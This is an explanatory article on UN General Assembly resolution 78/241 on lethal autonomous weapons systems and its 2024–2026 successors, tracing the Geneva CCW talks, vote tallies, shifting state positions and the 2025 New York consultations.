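# UN General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons and its follow-up, 2023–2026

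## Why the issue went to the General Assembly, and what resolution 78/241 asked for

Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was the UN General Assembly's first on weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others on these weapons and to report back at its next annual session. Governments have brought another text to the Assembly every autumn since.

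By 2023 diplomats had spent ten years discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The parties to that treaty decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision that all the others want. The General Assembly needs only a majority. Much of the argument over resolution 78/241 and its successors is about whether the Assembly took the issue out of Geneva, helped the talks there progress, or did neither.

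### The weapons

As a working description, an autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, as the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2023), noted in an informal briefing shortly before the resolution. The UN usually calls these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, an analysis for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, prefers to drop "lethal" because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and a system that only wounds people or wrecks equipment raises many of the same problems.

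Some weapons with autonomous functions are old. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives examples including missile defences, sentry systems and landmines, which need no operator once armed. Loitering munitions, which date from the 1980s, circle an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target, then dive into it. None of these weapons requires artificial intelligence. A machine can follow fixed rules about what to strike, though AI allows it to derive its behaviour from data and adjust to circumstances. This range of weapons helps explain why it is hard to agree on a definition. A broad definition would include air defences that armies have relied on for decades, while a narrow one might cover almost nothing now in service.

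### Ten years in Geneva

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). It is an umbrella treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, and the parties can add more. One of the five set a precedent for acting early by banning blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them.

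The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, after Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, warned about them in a report to the Human Rights Council. Angela Kane, who was the UN's top disarmament official in 2013, gave two reasons for using this treaty rather than the Assembly in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). A new protocol could be added to the CCW, and its consensus rule let any single state block a mandate or decision, which she thought was "clearly important to Member States". She also predicted that states opposed to a treaty on autonomous weapons would resist any move to the Assembly, because they would lose control of the issue there.

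Consensus in this setting means "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", according to a 2005 UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). A single state that dislikes a text can therefore block it by objecting, or let it pass by staying silent.

The early years went fairly smoothly. According to UNODA's timeline, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. The parties struggled to go further. In 2021 the Group met for 20 days but could not adopt a substantive report, so the chair had to issue the draft as a personal summary. Boulanin attributes much of that failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba, who opposed most of the draft. Many delegations had hoped the CCW's Review Conference that December would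 produce a real political commitment, but it mostly renewed the Group's existing mandate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the close that they would consider a route to a binding instrument outside the CCW.

In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let the Group adopt its agenda, arguing among other things that sanctions had kept its experts from flying directly to Geneva. The Group spent two of the session's five days on procedure. The chair then turned the session into an informal meeting, where delegations could talk but not make decisions. In July the Group adopted a report, but only after most of the substantive language had been removed. The report kept a recommendation to "intensify" the consideration of proposals.

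Russia was the most persistent objector, but other states also opposed a treaty. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one, lists Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents of a binding protocol at the 2021 conference. Unlike Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed voluntary measures of their own. In 2022 both acknowledged that these could coexist with a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Boulanin's view, states' positions had moved closer together but the written results did not reflect this, and that gap revived doubts about the forum.

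The case for consensus is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the negotiations, and a treaty they ignore may change little. Defenders of the CCW often make this argument, and the history of the Assembly's own treaties gives it some support.

### What the Assembly can do

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, allows them to discuss disarmament and make recommendations on it. Recommendations on international peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, while most other questions need a simple majority. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the few matters on which the Assembly can bind states, including the UN's regular budget, certain elections and the admission of members. Disarmament is not on that list, so a resolution on it does not oblige any state to change its weapons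 or laws.

The Assembly can start a process that ends in a treaty binding the states that join it. It has done so twice in recent years.

The formal process that led to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional arms, began in 2006 with a request for governments' views. More than 100 replied, and the Secretary-General published the replies in a 2007 report. According to UNODA (2013), an expert group followed in 2008, then a working group open to all members, and at the end of 2009 the Assembly decided to convene a negotiating conference for 2012. That conference ended without an agreed text, and a second one, in March 2013, also failed to reach consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly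 Say 'Yes'* lists the three votes against as North Korea, Iran and Syria.

The Assembly went further in overriding objections on nuclear weapons. In December 2016, after a working group recommended a ban treaty, it voted to convene negotiations in 2017. The negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to 1 with 1 abstention, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. But according to NTI, every state with nuclear weapons and most NATO members boycotted the talks. Kane wrote a year later that memories of those negotiations were "still very raw".

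The Arms Trade Treaty is the closer parallel to resolution 78/241, since it also began with a request for views and a report. But it took more than six years to get from that request, made in 2006, to an adopted text. The wording of the 2023 request also shows that it was not about a possible treaty, whereas the 2006 request was.

### From joint statement to draft resolution

On 21 October 2022 Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. Unusually, the signatories included both advocates of a treaty, such as Austria and Mexico, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea. They referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits" and described the two-tier approach as a point of growing convergence, but did not say whether the rules should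 be binding. According to *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, by the British advocacy group Article 36, the drafters left contentious issues like this one unresolved because they wanted the statement to have broad appeal.

Pressure for a treaty grew during 2023. In February, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed a communiqué calling for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* that states conclude a treaty by 2026. He repeated the 2026 deadline on 5 October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

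In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, Guterres and Spoljaric proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. They also said machines should not target people autonomously, which they called "a moral line that we must not cross". For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on targets, place, duration and scale of force, with a human able to step in and switch the system off. The target date was missed, and in August 2026 they renewed the appeal, still asking, according to the ICRC text, for negotiations to begin. They described the CCW's Review Conference that November as "the clearest path available".

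Austria put the draft resolution forward in the autumn of 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 43 sponsors, including Austria, Germany, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands and the Philippines. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada are not on the list, although all seven had joined the 2022 statement. The sponsors were a narrower group than the states behind that statement, and none was a permanent member of the Security Council.

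### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The resolution fits on two pages: nine preambular paragraphs, which set out the background, and four operative ones, which contain the action.

In the preamble, the Assembly first affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, naming the UN Charter, humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law. It then states, almost word for word from the 2022 statement, that new technologies hold "great promise" and could in some circumstances help to protect civilians. The third paragraph balances this with the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, also in the 2022 wording.

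In the fourth, which is new, the Assembly expresses concern about effects on global and regional stability, "including the risk of an emerging arms race", a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons to armed groups as well as states. The 2022 statement mentioned security only in general terms.

In the fifth paragraph the Assembly welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Geneva experts and underlines their "significant progress". That is generous given the Group's record in 2021 and 2022, but it did a little better in 2023, when its members converged on the view that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This arguably restates what the law already required. In the remaining four paragraphs the Assembly acknowledges work elsewhere: a Human Rights Council resolution of 2022; regional conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg and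 Trinidad and Tobago; a summit in the Netherlands; contributions from civil society and industry; and the Secretary-General's efforts under the New Agenda for Peace, though it omits his target date for a treaty.

Then the operative part:

1. The Assembly stresses the "urgent need" to address the challenges that these weapons raise, "in particular through" the Group of Governmental Experts, and to go on improving its understanding of the issues.
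2. It requests the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states, including on ways to address the challenges and on the role of humans in the use of force. He is to submit a "substantive report reflecting the full range of views received", with the views themselves in an annex, for the members to discuss at the 2024 session.
3. It asks him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry as well. These go into the annex in their original language.
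4. It places an item titled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the 2024 session.

Under paragraphs 2 and 3, the Secretary-General must reflect states' views in the body of the report, while the only stated requirement for other contributors' views is inclusion in the annex. The 2023 draft had come up under the broad agenda item "General and complete disarmament", but paragraph 4 gave the subject its own item from 2024.

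The Assembly did not define the weapons, and it used both "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems". China cited this confusion as one of its objections. The Assembly also did not ban the weapons or call for a moratorium on their development or use. It gave nobody a mandate to negotiate and set no deadline except the one for the report. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the vote but conceded that the text "does not go far enough to call for negotiations".

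The resolution was weaker in substance than the previous year's statement by 70 states. Those states had emphasised the necessity of human control, judgement and involvement, and had set out the two-tier approach. The resolution included the human role only as a topic on which to seek views, and left out the two tiers. These changes were probably needed to make the text acceptable to far more than 70 governments.

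### Whether the resolution moved the issue beyond the CCW

People often describe resolution 78/241 as the moment when the debate on autonomous weapons moved beyond the CCW. Russia's delegate complained to the First Committee that the text would undermine the Geneva experts and that transferring the issue to any other forum was counterproductive, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). India objected to "parallel mandates and processes".

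The resolution's wording does not support this. Paragraph 1 puts the Geneva experts first, and several governments stressed that this mattered to them. Poland, which voted in favour, called it crucial to retain the language tying the issue to the Group and the CCW. The United States also voted in favour but said it would not support a parallel process. The Assembly created no new body and scheduled no talks, whereas for nuclear weapons it had set up working groups and then a conference.

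The resolution also lacked most of what advocates of leaving Geneva had asked for. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2022 that a successful treaty process needs a shared aim of making new law, decisions by vote, a firm deadline and wide participation. Of these, the resolution provided only wider participation, and only in part. At least 65 UN members are not parties to the CCW, and they could now submit views and speak on autonomous weapons under a dedicated agenda item. Indonesia and Argentina gave this as a reason for voting yes. Brazil, whose ambassador had chaired the Geneva expert group in 2022 and 2023, thought the group itself might benefit if it heard from a wider audience.

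Still, the phrase "in particular through" left room for other forums. The Assembly had asked for a report and reserved time to discuss it, and some states that accepted the rest of the text thought this went too far. South Africa voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on paragraph 2, because the parties had already made their views known in Geneva and it wanted to protect the integrity of the process there. In effect, the Assembly opened a second forum for discussion but left the Geneva body in the lead. Paragraph 4 covered only the 2024 session, so Austria and its partners would have to propose another resolution to keep the subject on the agenda.

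## How the texts and the votes changed from 2023 to 2026

Austria and its partners brought a second text to the General Assembly in 2024 and a third in 2025, and a fourth came before the First Committee in October 2026. The 2024 text, resolution 79/62, gave the Assembly its own meeting on autonomous weapons. The 2025 text, resolution 80/57, provided for no new meeting but was the first in the series to mention negotiations in an operative paragraph. Overall support changed much less than the yes totals did, though a few important governments changed sides.

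### Resolution 79/62: two days in New York

On 2 December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/62, which called for two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss the report the Assembly had requested from the Secretary-General in 2023. Participants in informal consultations exchange views but cannot negotiate or decide anything. All UN members could take part, as could observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, scientists, companies and campaigners.

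Most of the conditions attached to the meeting protected the talks in Geneva. The consultations had to run "in full complementarity with" the Group of Governmental Experts and support its mandate. The Assembly invited the Group's chair to brief the meeting, and asked for it to take place after a session of the Group if possible. But the Assembly also wanted the meeting to cover proposals that the Group might not yet have discussed in detail, which gave the New York meeting some subjects of its own. Stop Killer Robots expected these to be ethics and human rights.

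The Assembly also made non-binding requests. It called on the Group to fulfil its mandate "as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025", although the mandate ran into 2026, and encouraged every UN member to join the CCW or at least attend the Group as an observer.

The preamble changed more than the operative part. The Assembly added international criminal law, under which courts can try individuals for war crimes, to the list of laws that apply to autonomous weapons. It reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a point on which the Geneva experts had converged in 2023. It also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a legally binding instrument with a two-tier approach. Neither the treaty nor the two tiers had appeared in 78/241. However, "noting" is weak language in UN drafting, and a government can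 note a call without intending to act on it.

The Assembly also reaffirmed its own role in international peace and security, citing its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". This was the closest the first three resolutions came to claiming that autonomous weapons were a matter for the Assembly as much as for the talks in Geneva.

In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the text "a small step forward" but complained that a few "highly-militarised states", which it did not name, had demanded changes that narrowed the text's scope. It was most disappointed that the Assembly had not called for treaty negotiations to start.

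### Resolution 80/57: no new meeting, but a mention of negotiations

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025. The operative part was back to four paragraphs, as in 2023. In the first, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but set no date, place or format. In the second, it stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of the CCW, and to bring more states into that treaty. In the fourth, it put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

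In the third and most important paragraph, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the Group's set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". None of the operative paragraphs of the two earlier resolutions contained a similar call. But the Assembly did not say when the negotiations should start, whether they should take place in Geneva, or whether they should produce a treaty, so governments that disagreed on all of these points could still vote for the resolution.

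The preamble no longer reaffirmed the Assembly's own role or referred to international criminal law. The Assembly now noted the Secretary-General's calls to "commence" negotiations, whereas the year before it had noted his calls to conclude them urgently. It added his remark that the work under the CCW was "moving in the right direction". It also praised the rolling text, the working draft that the Group's chair had been revising since 2024, as "a significant milestone".

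The Assembly had thus moved back towards Geneva as the forum, but had gone slightly further than before on the outcome. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots singled out the third paragraph as notable but regretted that there would be no more consultations in New York.

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series of Assembly resolutions on military uses of AI in general. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024, and adopted its successor by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, on the same day as resolution 80/57. The successor received 163 votes in committee, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), which is easy to confuse with the 163 votes for the autonomous weapons text in 2026.

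### Counting the votes

The First Committee, on which every UN member sits, votes on each draft in the autumn, and the plenary votes some weeks later. The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order. The percentages count abstentions as votes cast. For 2026, the table gives only the yes votes in committee.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Yes share in plenary | Members not voting in plenary |
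|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 91.0% | 26 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 90.2% | 9 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 92.7% | 16 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – | – |

Plenary yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, an increase noted in the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The rise mostly reflects attendance, as 17 more states voted in 2024. Abstentions rose by 4, no votes fell by 1, and the yes share went down slightly.

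The committee results support the same conclusion. In 2023, 164 states voted yes in committee on 1 November, but only 152 did so in the plenary on the last Friday before Christmas. It is unlikely that a dozen governments changed their minds between the two votes. In 2024 the yes total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the plenary, because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded yes votes in the plenary. The first resolution has the highest committee yes total of the four. The simplest reading is that about nine in ten voting states supported each of the first three texts.

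Votes on single paragraphs show which parts of the text some delegations were reluctant to support, although the numbers are small. Any delegation can request such a vote, and in November 2025 the committee held 11 of them before voting on the whole draft. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record of the session, gives the result on the "future negotiations" paragraph as 135 in favour, 5 against and 13 abstaining. The whole draft received 156 votes in favour, with 8 abstentions. Higher attendance accounts for 16 of the 21 additional yes votes, since fewer delegations took part in the paragraph votes. The paragraph on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty drew 14 abstentions, and the one noting the New York consultations "with appreciation" drew 15, the most of any paragraph.

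### Who changed sides

India moved furthest towards the resolutions. It voted against the first in 2023 because it objected to processes parallel to the CCW, then abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025. Its delegate thanked the sponsors for accommodating India's concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. India still abstained on the paragraph affirming that human rights law applies, saying this was outside the committee's subject. The 2025 text was much closer to what India had been asking for, since it didn't call for a new meeting in New York or reaffirm the Assembly's role.

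The United States, by contrast, voted yes in 2023, while saying it would not support a parallel process, and yes again in 2024, but voted no on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other five votes against as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

The worry about a parallel process cannot explain this change, because the United States voted yes in 2024, when the Assembly convened a meeting, and the Assembly convened nothing in 2025. The mention of future negotiations may have played a part, but a change of government in Washington probably mattered more. On the morning of 6 November, a few hours before the committee voted on autonomous weapons, the American delegate explained a vote against the separate draft on military AI. The delegate said the Trump administration would reject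 "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", described the draft as a step towards a "global governance regime" that would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, and pointed out that the US military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. This reasoning extends easily to the draft on autonomous weapons.

Israel also hardened its position, from abstaining in committee in 2023 (*Large majority against killer robots*, a German news blog's 2023 report of the vote) to voting no in 2025. Poland voted yes in 2023 but abstained in the 2025 plenary, along with Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine, which are also near Russia, neither opposed the 2025 text nor abstained, and the three Baltic states joined a statement supporting it with reservations.

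Russia voted against all three resolutions. In 2025, Russia, Israel and the United States, which all have advanced weapons programmes, were among the six states that voted against, and China abstained. The share of yes votes still rose that year because abstentions fell from 15 to 7. Among the major military powers, the United States switched from yes to no and India switched to yes.

The list of sponsors shrank as well. The 2023 draft had 43 sponsors, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Stop Killer Robots lists 27 sponsors in 2024 and 31 in 2025, none of them those three countries. The Netherlands has chaired the Geneva group since 2024, which may explain its absence. Belgium was the only NATO member still on the list in 2025.

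The General Assembly entry for resolution 80/57 in the UN's digital library names Russia and China as additional sponsors, which is probably a cataloguing error. Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, and neither appears on the draft or on Stop Killer Robots' list of sponsors. The entry also cites the Assembly's 51st meeting, although the vote took place at the 52nd, and names Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela as additional sponsors, although all four had sponsored the General Assembly draft from the day it was submitted.

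### The objections

Almost every critic said that autonomous weapons belong in the CCW. Russia argued this at greatest length, in a statement recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). It said that the CCW balances humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests and that all the key states take part in the Group. It repeated its 2023 warning that moving the subject elsewhere could undermine the Group. It also saw "no added value" in the New York consultations and argued that a standing item on the Assembly's agenda put pressure on the Geneva process.

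The complaint about duplication was stronger in 2024, when the Assembly was setting up a meeting, than in 2025, when it was not. Russia voted no both times. The remark about pressure is harder to dismiss, since the sponsors partly wanted to put pressure on the Geneva talks. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks the consensus rule protects the talks or paralyses them.

Russia and Israel had a stronger argument about the wording of the third paragraph of 80/57. In 2023 the CCW parties told the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". The Assembly left out both phrases and added the reference to future negotiations. Russia accused the sponsors of repeating only the parts of the mandate that suited them, and of trying to revise it. Israel gave this "prejudgment language" as its reason for voting no. The paragraph refers to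 the Group's mandate, so it arguably includes the omitted conditions, but the sponsors clearly chose what to emphasise.

China and Iran objected to the scope, repeating China's 2023 complaint about the mixing of two terms for these weapons, one with the word "lethal" and one without. China also said that the drafters had overlooked lethality as a core element. There are reasons to use the broader term, and Boulanin has argued for dropping "lethal". But without an agreed definition, a government cannot know which of its weapons a future instrument would cover, which is a reasonable concern before negotiating one.

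Russia disagreed with the sponsors on substance too. Its delegate argued that existing humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no modernising, and that human rights law is for peacetime. He said that these systems can outperform human operators and make errors less likely, so a text about risks alone is unbalanced. The Assembly did acknowledge in all three resolutions that new technologies might help protect civilians, which partly answers this objection. Russia also rejected "subjective" requirements such as ethical ones. Egypt took nearly the opposite view when it voted yes in 2023. According to the United Nations summary of its remarks, it told the committee that an algorithm might be able to determine what is legal, but never what is ethical.

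### What a yes vote meant

Some governments that voted yes explained that they were not endorsing a treaty. In November 2025 the United Kingdom spoke for 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. They supported the resolution's call for the Group to finish its work, but insisted that any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", which leaves room for a political declaration or guidelines. Two of the 15, Poland and Türkiye, later abstained in the plenary. None of the other 13 abstained or voted against the resolution.

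Austria introduced the same draft and told the committee that a legal framework with "clear red lines" remained a priority for it. China abstained, but its delegate said that states should agree on the defining characteristics of these weapons and then negotiate a legally binding instrument. China therefore stated a stronger commitment to a treaty than some states that voted yes, although a narrow enough definition could leave such a treaty with little to regulate.

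Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the committee vote on the fourth text in 2026. Those votes show support for a resolution, not necessarily for binding rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the same autumn, counts only governments that back the Group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations. Some of the remaining states may not have stated a position, and others are not parties to the CCW. Even so, the lower figure is a better guide to how many governments have said they are ready to negotiate.

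## What states said when asked: the 2024 report and the 2025 New York consultations

Governments also explained their positions, at more length, in the replies they sent the Secretary-General in 2024, after the Assembly asked him to collect views, and in the consultations in New York in May 2025. Taking part was voluntary both times, so the views expressed may not be typical of all governments. The replies and consultations are good evidence of which arguments governments make, but much weaker evidence of how many governments hold each view or what any of them would sign.

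### Who replied

On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office asked every member state and both observer states, the Holy See and Palestine, for their views. It also wrote to the other contributors named in resolution 78/241, including industry. The report, UN General Assembly document A/79/88, reproduces the replies received by 25 May. There were 43 from individual states, two from groups of states, one from the European Union, one from the ICRC and 28 from civil society, but none from an arms manufacturer.

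The UN released the report on 6 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Published counts of the replies vary because some replies were late and some states only signed a group's text. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) counts 91 replies, including 49 from single states and nine from groups or organisations of states. In *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, Klare and Liang (2024) count 73 states, a figure that must include some that sent no reply of their own. One group text was a communiqué that 22 Ibero-American countries had issued in March 2023, nine months before the Assembly asked for views.

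Those 49 states are about a quarter of the governments the UN asked. More than 100 had replied to the equivalent request about an arms trade treaty, so the number was low by comparison, although the Assembly welcomed the "high number of submissions" in resolution 79/62. The respondents included all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea. Only three African states, Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone, sent individual replies by the deadline, compared with 18 European states, although Sierra Leone included a communiqué in which West African states backed urgent treaty negotiations.

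The 2024 report summarises the states' replies without giving numbers or naming governments, using phrases such as "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed". It attributes both support for a treaty and the view that existing law is enough to "several States", so a reader cannot tell which group is larger. Some of the anonymous views can be traced. For example, the listed benefits include avoiding errors that stem from an operator's "moral, religious and ethical predisposition", which closely follows a sentence in Russia's reply.

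Automated Decision Research, which is linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, did count. Of the 58 replies from states and groups of states:

- 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation
- 36 supported a standard of human control
- 35 clearly supported negotiating a legally binding instrument
- 27 considered the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum
- 12 mentioned the need to ban systems that target people

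These figures count a group's text the same as a single government's, and they count some governments more than once. Costa Rica, for example, sent its own reply and also signed both group texts in the annex. The categories also overlap, because Bulgaria and Chile wanted a treaty and wanted it inside the CCW.

### Definitions and human control

Governments disagreed about whether they needed a definition of autonomous weapons before negotiating. China wanted to agree on technical characteristics first, while others thought negotiators could settle the definition as they drafted specific prohibitions. Several wanted to leave out existing air and missile defences, arguing that these systems are defensive and that their software follows fixed rules rather than probabilities.

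Russia proposed defining autonomous weapons narrowly, as "fully autonomous uncrewed technical weapons, other than ammunition", that work without any operator involvement. Read literally, this could exclude loitering munitions and any weapon whose operator has even a minor role. Palestine warned about the second gap, arguing that if pressing a button after activation counts as human intervention, a "mindless click" would be enough to take a weapon outside the rules.

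Many governments supported human control in principle, but they meant different things by it. Austria defines "meaningful human control" as requiring an operator who understands how the weapon works and has assessed the setting where it will be used. The operator then limits the duration, area, number of attacks and types of target as needed, and must be able to judge the foreseeable effects legally and morally.

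The United States replied that it does not use the term in its own policies, because a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". In its view, the issue is whether the machine carries out the intentions of commanders and operators. It added that the right level of human judgement varies with the situation, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

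Russia agreed that humans should have control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. It added that either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, which seems to allow one machine to supervise another. It rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", saying it has no legal bearing and politicises the discussion. India quoted the Geneva experts' 2023 conclusion that control is needed to comply with humanitarian law, and wanted future work to build on that conclusion.

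### Legal and ethical concerns, and possible benefits

States repeatedly raised two legal concerns in their replies. One is whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The other is who is responsible for a mistake. Austria wrote that accountability requires the people who authorise force to be able to explain and predict its effects. The United Kingdom wrote that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, so commanders and trained operators stay responsible however autonomous the weapon is. Both can be right about the law, but it is harder to say whether a court would in practice convict a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon did.

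Several governments also doubted that these weapons could comply with human rights law, which limits the use of force more strictly than the law of armed conflict does. Ireland warned that bias might lead a weapon to mistake civilian men for combatants. It cited a review of 133 biased AI systems, 44.2% of which showed gender bias, but these systems came from various economic sectors, so the review is indirect evidence about weapons. Costa Rica worried that drug traffickers could use autonomous weapons to guard shipments or attack the police.

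On ethics, Costa Rica objected that letting machines make life-and-death decisions "reduces human beings to mere data points". Several other governments thought applying humanitarian law properly was the best answer to ethical concerns.

India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all wrote that autonomy could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. India said that emerging technologies could "actually improve compliance" and asked others not to stigmatise them. The United States gave the most concrete examples, citing the Aegis and Patriot defence systems and missiles that lock onto a target after launch. It said that states have used such weapons for decades and that greater precision means less risk to civilians. This is a fair point about guided weapons in general, but Aegis and Patriot mostly shoot at aircraft and missiles, so their record does not establish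 whether a machine can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian.

### A new treaty or existing law

Austria wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that target people in a way that violates human dignity. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons to ensure meaningful human control.

The United States replied that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework". It and six allies had proposed draft articles that also follow the two-tier approach, but their first tier covers only weapons that by nature cannot be used lawfully. Governments can therefore endorse the two-tier approach whether they want new prohibitions or only a restatement of existing ones. The UN's summary, in which "many States" support the approach, does not show this disagreement.

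Russia saw "no convincing grounds for imposing any new limitations or restrictions", and considered even talks on rules of conduct premature. China was less sure that existing law is adequate. It suggested banning "unacceptable" systems through a legal instrument modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers, and taking measures to reduce the risks of "acceptable" ones. (According to Automated Decision Research's summary, China also proposed a legal instrument for acceptable systems, but this proposal is not in the UN's translation.) India did not choose between a treaty and existing law, referring to "any possible instrument" without prejudging its nature. It also repeated its 2023 objection to parallel mandates.

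These statements did not bind the states that made them. Argentina, for example, described itself in its reply as one of the countries behind a draft protocol on autonomous weapons, but abstained on resolution 80/57 in the plenary the following year.

### The Secretary-General's own conclusion

Guterres gives his own opinion in the last six paragraphs of the report. He writes that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "should be banned by international law" and repeats his call for a treaty by 2026. He first made that call in 2023, before any government had replied, so it is not a finding of the survey.

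He did cite the replies for support, pointing to "widespread recognition" that human control is essential. That is roughly fair, since many governments endorsed control in some form. But the states did not similarly agree on a treaty, and several saw no need for one, according to the same report. The Assembly was more careful in resolution 79/62, noting a "broadly shared view" only on the need to address the challenges.

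Guterres also suggested that states could hold informal consultations on the report. The Assembly took up the idea that autumn.

### Two days in New York

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. In the SIPRI yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe them as the first mandated UN meeting on autonomous weapons held in New York rather than Geneva. They report that 96 states attended, along with international organisations, campaigners and academics. Bruun also briefed the meeting as an expert.

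Guterres and Spoljaric opened the consultations with recorded calls for a treaty, although Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, acknowledged "some progress" in Geneva. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, then explained the Group's work. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called the rolling text his "best guess" at what the elements of a future instrument could be, and said that a call for a binding instrument went beyond the Group's mandate. To show how hard it is to define human involvement, he said that taking a device out of its box before use would "probably not" count, but that the Group still had to decide where to draw the line.

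Sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics followed, each starting with expert briefings. The choice of experts widened the discussion, with the UN human rights office briefing the legal session and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime briefing the security session. The Geneva talks concentrate on humanitarian law, and in den Bosch himself said that a narrow mandate, time pressure and few meeting days kept some topics off the Group's agenda.

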